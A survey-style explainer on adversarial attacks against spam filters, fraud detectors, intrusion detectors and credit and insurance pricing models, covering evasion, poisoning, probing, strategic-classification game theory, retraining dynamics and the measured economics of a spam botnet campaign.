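# Adversarial attacks on spam filters, fraud detectors, intrusion detectors, and loan and insurance pricing

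## Four kinds of automated decision and why they attract deception

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate attempt to make the model err, either by altering what it judges or by corrupting the data it learns from. Four kinds of model attract such attacks because some of the people who supply their inputs profit when the model is wrong: spam filters, card-fraud detectors, network intrusion detectors, and the models that lenders and insurers use to price applicants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates demonstrations against spam filters to 2004, nine years before the better-known results on neural networks that recognise images.

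The operator of a model is the organisation that runs it and bears the consequences of its errors. An attacker is a person who alters inputs or training data to get a decision the operator would not knowingly make.

### One input to each system

A spam filter decides whether an email, such as one offering cheap medicine, goes to the inbox or the junk folder. It measures properties of the email, called features, such as which words occur, how many links it has, and how much spam the sending address has produced before. From these the model computes a score, often a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the email is to be spam. The email goes to the junk folder if its score passes a set value, called the threshold. Large providers combine several such judgements. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes Gmail's filter as a combination of a reputation system,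 a large linear classifier, a neural network and other parts that Google keeps secret. If the filter lets spam through, the spammer reaches a possible buyer and the provider has an annoyed user.

A card payment carries less information than an email. The amount, merchant and country do little to distinguish a thief's purchase from the owner's, so the model also needs the card's history. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) studied more than 30 million real transactions with 30 features each. It added 13 aggregated features computed from past behaviour, such as the total spent in the same country over the last 24 hours. A thief chooses the amount but usually does not know the owner's habits. *ARMS* (2020) describes a system for managing fraud rules. The model returns a score between 0 and 1, and a list of rules then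 accepts the payment, declines it or alerts an investigator. Some rules depend only on a feature, such as an amount above a risky level, and not on the score. If the system accepts a thief's payment, the thief keeps the goods at the expense of a bank or merchant.

The features of a network connection might be its duration, the number of bytes sent in each direction, and how many other connections the same machine opened in the last few seconds. Some intrusion detectors learn from labelled examples of known attacks. Others learn what ordinary traffic looks like and flag departures from it, a method called anomaly detection. Detectors respond to a suspected attack by blocking the connection or alerting an analyst, and an intruder who avoids both gains time inside the network.

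A loan model may use an applicant's stated income, existing debts, and share of available credit already in use to predict the chance of default. A car insurance model may use an address, yearly mileage, and past claims to predict the cost of future claims. The operator may refuse an applicant based on this score, but just as often uses it to set a price. A borrower whose interest rate follows the score gains from even a small reduction in it, whereas a spammer gains nothing from a lower score unless it falls below the filter's threshold.

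### Thresholds and the price of caution

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 card payments in a day, 200 of them fraudulent, and can set its cutoff for refusing payments at either of two scores. The figures are invented.

| Refuse at a score of | Frauds refused | Frauds approved | Genuine payments refused | Genuine payments approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 120 | 80 | 180 | 99,620 |
| 0.5 or more | 160 | 40 | 1,440 | 98,360 |

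Recall is the share of bad inputs that the model catches, which is 60% in the upper row and 80% in the lower. A false alarm is a legitimate input that the model treats as bad. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 stops 40 more frauds but turns away 1,260 more honest customers, about 32 for each extra fraud stopped. The change saves the bank money only if a missed fraud costs it more than about 32 times as much as an offended customer. At 0.5, nine in ten refusals fall on honest people, even though the model misclassifies under 1.5% of genuine payments. This happens because fraud is so rare that even a small error rate on genuine payments produces far more false alarms than caught frauds.

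Attackers benefit from this trade-off. A thief who lowers a payment's score from 0.85 to 0.75 gets it approved under the looser rule, and the bank can catch it only by declining more of its own customers' payments.

### Why outsiders can reach these models

An attacker can reach these systems without breaking in. An email address accepts messages from strangers, and a lender that advertises loans wants applications. Vassilev and colleagues regard attacks that use the normal interface and assume no inside knowledge of the model as the most practical.

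The person who prompts a decision can often see the result. A spammer can open an account with the provider and check where a test message lands, and a borrower sees the offer. Operators respond by hiding their rules. *Strategic Classification* (2015), the paper that formalized the gaming of classifiers, notes that fear of gaming is a common reason for such secrecy and a major concern in credit scoring. Thieves learn less from card payments. As *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) points out, an approved payment does not prove that the thief has fooled the system, because an investigator may examine it later and block the card. On the system that Nguyen and colleagues measured, operators blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day; most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. The delay gives the thief more time to spend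 but makes it harder to learn what triggered the block, since any of several payments could have given the fraud away.

Spam and fraud change constantly, so operators retrain their models, partly on data from outsiders. Email users, for example, report messages as "not spam". In the card-fraud system described in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), one of two component models learns from investigators' verdicts on recent alerts. How easily an attacker can abuse retraining depends largely on who supplies the label, the correct answer attached to each training example. A spammer with many accounts can supply both the message and the label, and Bursztein reports that spammers have tried this on Gmail. A card thief supplies the payment, but the investigator or the card's owner says whether it was fraud.

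Operators limit how many payments they flag because false alarms block genuine payments and take up investigators' time. The model that judges a card payment while the customer waits has about a tenth of a second to decide. Its designers favour precision (the share of refusals that are correct) over recall (the share of fraud that is caught) to avoid refusing genuine payments. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a large part of fraud gets past this stage. At the later stage, human investigators can examine only a small, fixed number of alerts each day, so a fraudulent payment can escape review if it looks less suspicious than the payments that fill the day's quota.

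Repeated attempts make deception more likely to succeed. If a filter catches 99% of spam and each attempt is independent, a spammer who tries *n* times gets at least one message through with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. Identical messages would fail together, so the attempts have to differ. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), they found that attackers seldom succeed on the first try, even when they know every component, and they recommend that a system stop answering after several bad inputs. How much such a limit hurts attackers depends on what another attempt requires. Another email takes almost nothing, another payment uses up part of a small stock of stolen cards, and another loan application needs a plausible identity. Whether another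 attempt is worthwhile also depends on what attackers earn.

### Evasion, poisoning and probing

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Poisoning means supplying false training data or false feedback so that the next version of the model errs. In the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, evasion happens once the model is in use and poisoning happens while it is learning. The taxonomy also classifies some attacks that tamper with the model's internal parameters as poisoning, but a spammer or a borrower rarely has that access.

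Attackers also differ in what they want from an error. Most seek what the taxonomy calls an integrity violation, a wrong decision that benefits them, such as delivering spam or approving a fraudulent payment. Others want an availability breakdown. For example, an attacker who trains a spam filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam makes it flag more legitimate mail until people stop using it, and the spam then gets through.

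Probing means submitting inputs to learn from the decisions how a model behaves. The NIST taxonomy lists it as a capability, "query access", that other attacks use, rather than as a separate attack class. Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, use an older name, "exploratory attack", and place it beside evasion and poisoning. A prober who sees the exact score can tell whether each small change helped, while one who sees only "approved" or "refused" must search for the point where the answer flips. Either can use the answers to train a surrogate model, a copy of the target on which to test attacks in private. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a model. That is a small number for someone querying a cloud service, but far more than a thief with a dozen cards could make.

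Much of the research on evasion concerns images, where the attacker tries to make changes too small for a person to notice. Evtimov and colleagues observe that most attackers of real systems cannot make such tiny changes and do not have to, and that crude attacks are more likely and just as hard to stop. The attacker's real constraint is that the altered input must still do its job. A rewritten spam message must still sell something, and malicious traffic must still follow the network's protocols. Researchers therefore distinguish the feature space, the numbers a model takes as input, from the problem space, the actual emails, payments or traffic from which those numbers are computed. An attack worked out only in the feature space may not correspond to any email or connection that someone could send. A common solution is mimicry, in which the attacker makes a malicious input resemble ordinary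 legitimate ones.

### Lying, gaming and improving

Spammers, card thieves and intruders have interests directly opposed to the operator's. A thief can change the amount or timing of a payment, but the card is still stolen, so the model makes an error each time it approves such a payment. Loan and insurance applicants are a more mixed group.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each want a loan that the model would refuse. Anna earns £28,000 and writes £40,000 on the form. Ben and Carla each owe £4,000 on a credit card with a £5,000 limit, so both use 80% of their available credit. Ben opens another card with the same limit and doesn't use it. Carla pays off £2,000 of her debt. The figure given to the model is now 40% for both of them.

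Anna has lied. Ben has gamed the score, and *Strategic Classification* uses "gaming" only for methods like his, which are "not dishonest or against the rules" but bring an unintended advantage. Carla may have become a better risk. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) define gaming as changing the prediction without changing the true outcome, and improvement as changing both. By that definition Anna belongs with Ben, since neither has become more likely to repay. The literature uses these terms loosely. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), for example, counts both opening credit lines and cheating on tests as manipulation.

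Only lying and gaming damage the model's accuracy. Suppose 1,000 accepted borrowers share a score at which 4% default, which gives 40 defaults. If 200 people like Ben reach that score while their true risk stays at 12%, they add 24 defaults, and the total is 64 where the model predicted 48. If the newcomers are instead 200 people like Carla, whose risk has really fallen to 4%, they add 8 and the total matches the prediction. The calculation assumes that people's feature values change but the relation between those values and repayment stays the same, as Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) do explicitly in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*.

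That assumption can fail even for Carla. Paying down her card debt makes her safer if heavy card debt itself causes default. But if a low balance is only a sign of steady habits, and she borrowed the £2,000 from her brother the week before applying, she is as risky as before and has gamed the score without meaning to. The operator cannot tell which is true from the form because, as *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) stresses, the classifier observes only the reported values. The operator also cannot sort features into safe and gameable ones by inspection. Miller and colleagues show that a rule built on a mere symptom can still encourage improvement if applicants find it easier to change the cause along with the symptom than to fake the symptom alone. This depends on the manipulation cost, which is the money, effort or risk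 it takes a person to change a feature by a given amount. Formal models of strategic classification, the theory of classifiers whose subjects change their features in response to the rule, start from this cost.

Gaming does not always hurt the operator, either. A lender may mistakenly refuse a reliable borrower who has little credit history, and if she opens a credit card to raise her score, the lender gains a good customer. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* studies rules that let qualified applicants raise their scores this way while pushing unqualified ones towards real improvement. Terms like "gaming" also reflect the operator's point of view, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge. They cite scholars who think gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exert some control over rules that govern them.

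### What different kinds of evidence can reveal

Theorists can use a formal model to work out how a rational person would respond to a decision rule, but they have to assume what each change costs. Measurements of criminal earnings provide some real figures for the incentive. Laboratory experiments show whether an attack works against a particular model, given stated knowledge and access, but not whether anyone would try it. In a field experiment, researchers can watch real people respond to real payments and estimate manipulation costs directly, though only for one population and one product. Lending and insurance records cover far more money and far more people, but researchers have to infer from patterns who lied and who merely adapted. Operators' logs contain the attempts on live systems that somebody noticed, and surveys show what practitioners worry about and prepare for. A case report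 can prove that a given bypass or fraud took place, but it can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody has counted the failed attempts or the undetected successes.

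## What game theory predicts when people are paid to change their score

A person who wants a favourable decision from a model can weigh the value of that decision against what it would take to change the features that count against them. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, uses this comparison to predict who will change what. It also covers the operator, who may choose a different rule because they expect people to adapt to it. The first systematic attempt at this kind of analysis dealt with spam.

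### The spammer's cheapest disguise

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between the filter's operator and a spammer, each with their own payoffs. In their experiments, the operator gained 1 for each email filed correctly and lost 1 for each spam message missed. The operator also lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate email junked, depending on the version of the game. The spammer gained 20 for each spam message delivered and, in the simplest version, lost 1 for each word added to disguise it, so adding more than 20 words to a message was never worthwhile.

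The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which gives each word a number reflecting how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds the numbers up. Suppose, with invented figures, that an email scores 6 points above the threshold and that getting it through is worth 20 to the spammer. Deleting the link to the shop would lower the score by 6 but cost 15 in lost sales. Adding three innocent words would lower the score by 2 each and cost only 3 in total, so the spammer adds the words. Finding the lowest-cost combination of changes is computationally hard when there are many features with different costs, but Dalvi and colleagues found an approximate method that took about half a second per email in their slowest scenario.

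The operator can run the same search in reverse. For each email that arrives, the operator works out which spam messages a spammer would have turned into exactly this one, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every original x whose best disguise is x′

The spammer sends a message unchanged if it already passes the filter or would cost too much to disguise. When the operator receives a message x′, it compares the probability that a spammer would have sent x′ with the probability that a legitimate sender would have written it, and makes the decision with the higher expected payoff.

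Dalvi and colleagues tried this on mail from a linguistics discussion list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the simulated spammers added words and all 481 afterwards. The adjusted filter missed 93. It also junked no legitimate mail, while the ordinary filter had junked two messages, because its formula is based on the assumption that spammers always disguise a recognisable message when they can do so easily. The formula therefore gives an undisguised message of this kind no chance of being spam, and a spammer who skipped the disguise would get it delivered. The adjusted filter works against the attacker the operator has assumed, who knows every weight in the original filter and does not suspect that the operator has adjusted it.

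### How many attempts a cheap evasion takes

Real spammers do not know the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much an attacker could achieve by probing alone. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, can submit any other message, and sees only whether it gets through. The attacker looks for a message that gets through and is as close as possible to the one they want to send, with a known penalty for each change. They do not need to reconstruct the whole filter to do this.

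They proved results for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the products and compare the total with a threshold. If the features are continuous quantities, the attacker can find an evasion whose cost is within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, for any small ε. The number of queries is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and of the length of the numbers involved. The proof works because, under a linear rule, one feature always gives the largest drop in score per unit of cost, so the lowest-cost evasion changes only that feature. The attacker finds it by comparing the features' weights, which can be learned by probing for the points where the decision flips.

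Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present, are harder for the attacker because they cannot be adjusted gradually until the decision flips. Lowd and Meek showed that finding out whether a given word ever affects the decision can be computationally intractable. If every change matters equally to the attacker, though, the attacker can still find an evasion that uses at most twice the minimum number of changes. The method starts from a message that gets through and repeatedly reduces the number of differences between it and the desired message, without learning most of the weights.

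In a simulation with filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, the evasions were better than the proof guarantees. Half of them had a cost no more than 17% above the minimum, and the worst had a cost 50% above it. But the method needed many queries. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median was 261,000 queries against a naive Bayes filter and 119,000 against a second type of linear filter. With lists of 1,000 words, the median was between 9,000 and 25,000. Lowd and Meek point out that they designed the method for ease of proof and that an attacker who knows the domain could use far fewer queries. Still, a polynomial bound limits how fast the number of queries grows, and the number can be large. The proof also assumes that the filter doesn't change during the attack. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about a filter would still defeat it after retraining, and whether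 similar methods could uncover a pricing formula such as the one behind car insurance rates.

### A published rule and a price per point

Lending is a different game from spam filtering because a lender wants some of its applicants to succeed. This also makes it natural for the operator to move first by announcing a rule, an order of moves that economists call a Stackelberg game. Brückner and Scheffer proposed a Stackelberg game for learned classifiers in 2011, motivated by spam filtering. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) describes it as among the first. *Strategic Classification* extended the idea to people such as students and borrowers. In its version, the operator knows what it costs to change each feature and publishes a classifier. Each person sees the classifier and changes features if the gain from acceptance exceeds the cost of the cheapest change that would get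 them accepted. The operator's payoff is the share of people classified correctly according to what they were before they changed anything.

Suppose a lender approves applicants with a credit score of 650 or more, and 650 is exactly the right place to divide good risks from bad ones. Applicants can raise their scores for $20 a point by methods that don't improve their ability to repay. If the loan is worth $600 to them, they will spend up to $600 to buy as many as 30 points, so everyone with a score of 620 or more gets the loan. If it is worth $2,000, they will buy up to 100 points, and everyone with 550 or more gets it. With the same cutoff and the same price per point, the lender approves a much riskier group when the loan is worth more to applicants.

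The lender can anticipate this and raise its threshold. If it requires 680 for the $600 loan, only people who start at 650 or more find it worthwhile to reach that score, and these are the people it wants to lend to. For the $2,000 loan, it would have to require 750. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a similar example, in which raising the threshold from 50 to 52 restores perfect accuracy.

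| Loan's worth to the applicant | Threshold | Lowest starting score that gets in | Cost to a good applicant who starts at 660 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | 650 | 620 | $0 |
| $600 | 680 | 650 | $400 |
| $2,000 | 650 | 550 | $0 |
| $2,000 | 680 | 580 | $400 |
| $2,000 | 750 | 650 | $1,800 |

The last column shows that qualified applicants pay for the lender's accuracy. Under the old threshold, only unqualified applicants bought points, since qualified ones already passed. At 680, unqualified applicants stop buying points because it costs more than the loan is worth to them. For example, someone at 630 would need to spend $1,000 to get a loan worth $600. Qualified applicants between 650 and 680 now spend up to $600 each to show that they are qualified. An applicant at exactly 650 spends the full value of the loan.

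Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, showed that this pattern is general. They define the social burden of a rule as the average cost to a qualified person of doing what it takes to be accepted, whether or not that person goes ahead. As the operator raises the threshold above the level that would be best if nobody adapted, accuracy improves at first and then falls. The burden never falls, and every gain in accuracy over the starting level comes with a higher burden. Among the thresholds an operator would sensibly consider, the best one for the operator is therefore the worst for qualified applicants. Milli and colleagues argue for a threshold between the starting level and the operator's best, and they criticize earlier work for considering only the institution's interests. Their proof assumes that any change that makes someone look like a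 better risk has a cost, and that larger improvements cost more, so it would not cover a feature that people can fake at no cost.

### Unequal costs and unavoidable errors

The lender in the table could restore perfect accuracy only because all applicants for a given loan had the same costs and the same gains. Suppose instead that Dana starts at 655 and is a good risk, but pays $30 for each point because she has little spare cash and no one to advise her. Ed starts at 630 and is a bad risk, but pays only $10 because he knows how scoring works. For a loan worth $600, Dana would pay for up to 20 points, reaching 675, and Ed for up to 60, reaching 690. No threshold can then admit Dana and refuse Ed. Any threshold up to 675 admits both, any above 690 refuses both, and any in between admits only Ed. Differences in what the loan is worth to each applicant would have the same effect, since how many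 points a person will pay for depends on the gain divided by the cost per point.

If these differences are between groups, the groups' burdens differ too. Milli and colleagues consider two groups whose qualified members have identical features, but one group pays κ times as much as the other for every change. The gap between the groups' burdens is then (κ − 1) times the burden of the group that pays less, so it grows whenever the operator raises the threshold. If one group pays $20 a point and the other pays $30, κ is 1.5, and an average burden of $300 in the first group means $450 in the second.

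A gap in burden can also arise when costs are equal, if the qualified members of one group start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues found that among 301,536 American credit scores, black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. They calculated that raising the lending threshold would widen the gap in burden at every cost per point they tried. The scores and repayments are real but the costs are assumed, so the calculation shows the direction of the effect but not its size in dollars.

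### Why easily changed features deserve less weight

An operator who sets a price rather than a yes-or-no cutoff can respond to gaming by making the price depend less on the score. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out how far to go. Each person has a natural score η, which is what the operator wants to know, and a gaming ability γ. The operator sees only the final score x and makes an offer that rises by β for each point of x. People respond to this weight, and the score becomes

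x = η + mβγ

where m measures how easy the feature is to manipulate in general. A higher weight produces more gaming. If γ were the same for everyone, the operator could subtract the same amount from every score and lose nothing. Because it varies, a high score may come from a good risk or from a skilled gamer, and the final score alone does not show which. Frankel and Kartik also note a case in which differences do no harm: if better risks always find it cheaper to raise their scores, the operator can still tell people apart, as employers can when able students find education easier.

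The illustration uses three values of the weight β. A naive operator estimates β from data collected before anyone had a reason to game it, and gets 1. If the operator keeps re-estimating β as people react to each new value, it settles at 0.7, which is the best weight for the data it produces. But the operator would do better still by committing to 0.6.

The arithmetic is simple enough to follow if gaming ability is unrelated to the natural score. Measure the operator's error as the average squared difference between offer and natural score, and choose units in which ignoring the score altogether gives an error of 1. With a suitable amount of variation in gaming ability (m² times the variance of γ equal to 0.875), the error for a weight β is

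(1 − β)² + 0.875β⁴

The first term is the error from using too little of the real information in the score, and the second is the error from gaming. The naive weight of 1 gives an error of 0.875, which is hardly better than ignoring the score. In this instance, re-estimating the weight to 0.7 reduces the error to 0.30, and the best weight, about 0.61, reduces it only slightly further, to 0.27. If the feature becomes twice as easy to manipulate, so that m doubles, the best weight falls to about 0.43.

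Because 0.7 is the best fit to the current data, lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm to the fit. It also reduces everyone's gaming, which makes the data more accurate, and this gain is larger than the loss. But the operator has to commit to the lower weight. Once the weight is 0.6 and people game less, a fresh estimate gives about 0.75, and an analyst who follows the data will raise the weight again. Competition also pushes the weight up. Frankel and Kartik argue that a bank that deliberately underuses credit information puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals, so a market of many banks should end up at 0.7 even though all of them would get more accurate information at 0.6.

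*Strategic Classification* takes the same principle to its extreme. In its main case, each feature has a fixed cost per unit, and the best rule to publish weights the features in proportion to these costs and uses the data only to set the threshold. This is because people will make any change that is free, so the operator can rely only on the total cost of the changes they would need to make. A feature that costs almost nothing to change, such as the number of words in a review, gets almost no weight even if it predicts well. The rule is best only if the operator has the costs right and everyone responds as predicted. The paper also proposes hybrids that mix the cost-based weights with those of a conventional classifier, and in its tests these often had the better balance of accuracy and resistance to gaming.

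### When repeated retraining settles down

Operators rarely solve such equations. They retrain on recent data and hope the cycle of adaptation ends. Suppose a lender judges stated incomes against a benchmark, reset each year to the average stated income. Applicants exaggerate more when the benchmark is higher, so the average stated income is $20,000 plus half the benchmark. Starting from $30,000, the benchmark goes to $35,000, then $37,500, then $38,750, and approaches $40,000 in ever smaller steps. If applicants instead added $1,200 for every extra $1,000 on the benchmark, each step would be larger than the last and the benchmark would never settle.

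*Performative Prediction* (2020) proved a general version of this. The title refers to predictions that change the thing they predict. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, one that is the best fit to the data it brings about, if

ε < γ / β

The letters have new meanings here. The sensitivity ε is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The value γ is how sharply the operator's measure of error rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β limits how abruptly the slope of that error can change when the model or the data shift. In the benchmark example with squared error, γ and β are both 1, so a reaction of 0.5 passes the test and a reaction of 1.2 fails it. The error must also curve upwards everywhere, a property called strong convexity. The paper shows that without this property, retraining may fail to converge however weakly people react.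 The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states that convergence is not guaranteed if any one of the conditions fails.

Dalvi and colleagues had already found that when a simulated spammer and a filter adapted to each other round after round, the filter's payoff kept alternating between two values. The spammer added the words most typical of legitimate mail, so the retrained filter stopped counting those words as evidence that a message was legitimate, and the spammer dropped them. Once the words had disappeared from spam, the next filter counted them as evidence again, and the spammer went back to adding them.

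A stable model is not necessarily a good one. Frankel and Kartik's weight of 0.7 is stable but slightly worse than it could be. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs an example in which the only stable model is the operator's worst available choice, and the gap between it and the best can be arbitrarily large. In this example, retraining reliably converges to the worst model when the strength of people's reactions is between half the limit γ/β and the limit itself. The example is artificial, but it means that an operator cannot take steady performance after several rounds of retraining as evidence that the rule is good.

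### Unknown costs and hidden rules

Most of these results assume that the operator knows what it costs people to change each feature. *Strategic Classification* tested how much errors in those costs matter, using 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It assigned rough costs to 15 features by judgement. Features that a spammer would lose something by changing, such as the presence of contact details, got a cost of 1, and features that are easy to change, such as the number of capital letters, got 0.1. It then computed how spammers with somewhat different true costs would respond. The paper's rule still classified more accurately than a standard linear classifier, even when the amount of gaming was small. This is good evidence that the costs need not be exact, but the spammers' responses were simulated, and the simulation assumed that every spammer responded optimally.

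The form of the costs matters as well as their size. The efficient method in *Strategic Classification* requires costs to be "separable", which roughly means that each state has a fixed value and the cost of moving from one to another is the difference between their values. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* calls this a strong and somewhat unrealistic requirement. For general costs, *Strategic Classification* proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that the problem remains hard even for an operator who only wants a rule that no small adjustment would improve.

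Operators might learn the costs from experience instead. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), people arrive one at a time, and the operator adjusts the rule after each response. The operator never sees people's true features or manipulation costs, and the costs may differ from person to person. The paper evaluates such a method by comparing its average loss with that of the best fixed rule in hindsight, accounting for how people would have responded to that rule. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) measured the costs on real people in a field experiment.

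The other common assumption is that people see the rule and respond to it perfectly. Milli and colleagues doubt this, citing self-published romance authors who traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations, which suggests that knowledge of a rule spreads gradually. They propose that the operator raise the threshold gradually too, so that good applicants do not bear the full burden before the gaming begins. *Strategic Classification* warns that keeping the rule secret may not prevent gaming, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions, as Lowd and Meek's attacker does.

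An operator who cannot keep a rule secret can still make it unpredictable. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, analysed a game in which neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. The attacker keeps the reward from an attack even if it is detected, but detection carries a penalty, such as the loss of future attacks. If the operator used one fixed threshold, attackers would settle just below it, and the operator would then want to lower it. The game reaches equilibrium only when the operator picks the threshold at random from a range, with probabilities that make every attack in that range equally profitable on average. If detection costs a card thief $500, for instance, the chance of detection should rise by 20 percentage points for each extra $100 stolen. The attackers mimic normal behaviour, but only the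 part of it that pays best. Random thresholds are harder to justify in lending, where two identical applicants could get different answers.

### Treating the attacker's aims as uncertain

Dritsoula and colleagues still assume that each side knows the other's payoffs. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, regard this as the basic mistake of the whole line of work since Dalvi, because people who commit fraud do not disclose their costs and aims. They propose adversarial risk analysis instead, which advises only the operator and treats the attacker's action as a random event whose probability has to be estimated.

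The operator guesses the attacker's gain from success, cost of attacking, willingness to take risks and beliefs about the filter, and puts a range around each guess. A computer draws values from these ranges, works out the best attack for an attacker with those values, and repeats this many times. The share of draws that lead to a particular disguise is the estimated probability of that disguise. The operator then uses Dalvi's formula but weights each possible original message by this probability, whereas Dalvi's version counts each message fully or not at all.

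Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and an email arrives that matches 2 in every 1,000 legitimate messages. No spammer would write it from scratch, but spammers could rewrite 10 in every 1,000 spam messages to look like it. Under Dalvi's assumptions, if the operator believes the rewriting costs slightly less than it earns, spammers rewrite all 10 and the email is five times as likely to be spam as legitimate. If the operator believes it costs slightly more, they rewrite none and the email is certainly legitimate. A tiny change in an uncertain estimate therefore reverses the conclusion. If the operator instead simulates attackers and 30% of them would do the rewriting, the odds are 3 to 2 in favour of spam, and the operator should deliver the email if junking a legitimate message is more than one and a half times as bad as missing a spam message.

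The approach leads to a regress, because the attacker's choice depends on what the attacker expects the filter to do, which depends on what the attacker thinks the operator believes about attackers, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues stop at the level where the operator has no further information and use a neutral distribution there. The operator must also supply ranges for the attacker's gains and costs. If those ranges are far from the true values, the simulation will give wrong results with high confidence, so the method still requires some knowledge of what attackers earn and spend.

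## What attackers earn and what an attack costs them

An attacker who wants money will keep up a campaign for as long as it brings in more than it costs. For *n* attempts, the expected profit is

profit = n × p × y − C

where p is the pass rate (the share of attempts that get past the model), y is the average yield of an attempt that gets past it, and C is the total cost. The yield is usually a small number, because most people who receive a spam message delete it. Game theorists mostly assume values for the gains and costs, but for some kinds of attack researchers have measured them.

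Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 million spam emails cost $1,000 to send and that each one that reaches an inbox earns 2 cents on average. If the filter catches 99% of them, 100,000 arrive and earn $2,000, which leaves a profit of $1,000. If it catches 99.6%, 40,000 arrive and earn $800, and the spammer loses $200. The spammer breaks even when the filter catches 99.5%. Sending more mail does not help, because cost and revenue grow at the same rate, so twice as many emails would double the loss. The filter's operator can therefore make the campaign unprofitable even if tens of thousands of messages still get through.

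The formula also gives the most an evasion is worth. If a disguise raises the pass rate from 1% to 2%, it brings in another $2,000, so the spammer gains if the disguise costs less than that. But if the disguise makes the message so odd that it halves the share of readers who buy, y falls to 1 cent and the gain disappears.

### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million emails

Researchers can look up what spammers pay for delivery and what commission they earn, but the share of recipients who buy is much harder to find. To measure it, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, took over a small part of Storm, an active botnet (a network of computers that criminals had infected and controlled remotely). Storm's "worker" machines sent the spam, fetching their message templates and address lists through other infected machines that acted as go-betweens. The researchers infected eight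 machines of their own, let Storm use them as go-betweens, and replaced the links in the templates that passed through.

The workers still sent the same spam to the same people, but the links now led to the researchers' copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. The copy recorded what visitors put in their baskets and showed an error page when they tried to check out, so nobody lost money or card details. The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008.

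| Stage | Number | Emails sent for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | 1 |
| Accepted by the recipient's mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 4 |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 33,000 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 12.4 million |

The 28 baskets were worth $2,731.88, or about $8 for every million emails. Spam-sending services at the time charged a little under $80 per million. A spammer who used one would have spent about $1,000 on delivery for each sale of less than $100, and would probably have owed the pharmacy half of that sale. Kanich and colleagues calculate that hired delivery would have had to be 20 times cheaper to be worth buying.

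Yet the campaign went on. The researchers think Storm's operators were sending the pharmacy spam for themselves, so their main cost was labour, perhaps two or three good programmers. The evidence is indirect but fairly strong. The pharmacy spam went to almost exactly the same mix of email domains as the spam that infected new machines, which only the botnet's owners had a reason to send.

The researchers' machines handled about 1.5% of Storm's workers. Scaling their results up to all of Storm, the pharmacy campaign would have earned about $7,000 a day, and $3.5 million in a year of continuous sending, before the pharmacy took its share. That is good revenue for a small team, but far below the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that an IBM employee had estimated for Storm. The scaled figures are also rough because they are based on only 28 sales. Chance alone gives a 95% range of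 about 19 to 40 sales, and some of the 28 buyers might not have completed the purchase.

Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their conversion rate to other campaigns, with good reason. The best-known earlier figure came from a 2003 newspaper investigation of one man who advertised a herbal stimulant. It works out to one sale for every 2,800 emails, more than 4,000 times Storm's rate.

### Weak filters keep the campaign alive

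Kanich and colleagues also had Storm send its spam to test accounts. About 1 in 15,000 pharmacy emails reached the inbox at Gmail, 1 in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. These three providers received about a sixth of all the spam. If the test accounts were typical, roughly 1,000 of the campaign's emails reached inboxes at the three providers, far too few to account for 10,522 visits. Unless many people clicked on links in their junk folders, most of the visitors must have used other providers. The researchers found many smaller mail domains with no effective protection.

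The pass rate in the formula is therefore an average over strong and weak filters, and most of the spammer's income comes from the weak ones. Even a perfect filter at Gmail would have made almost no difference to Storm's profit, because Gmail's users already contributed almost nothing to it. A single operator can make a campaign lose money, as in the invented example, only if it protects a large share of the people who would otherwise buy.

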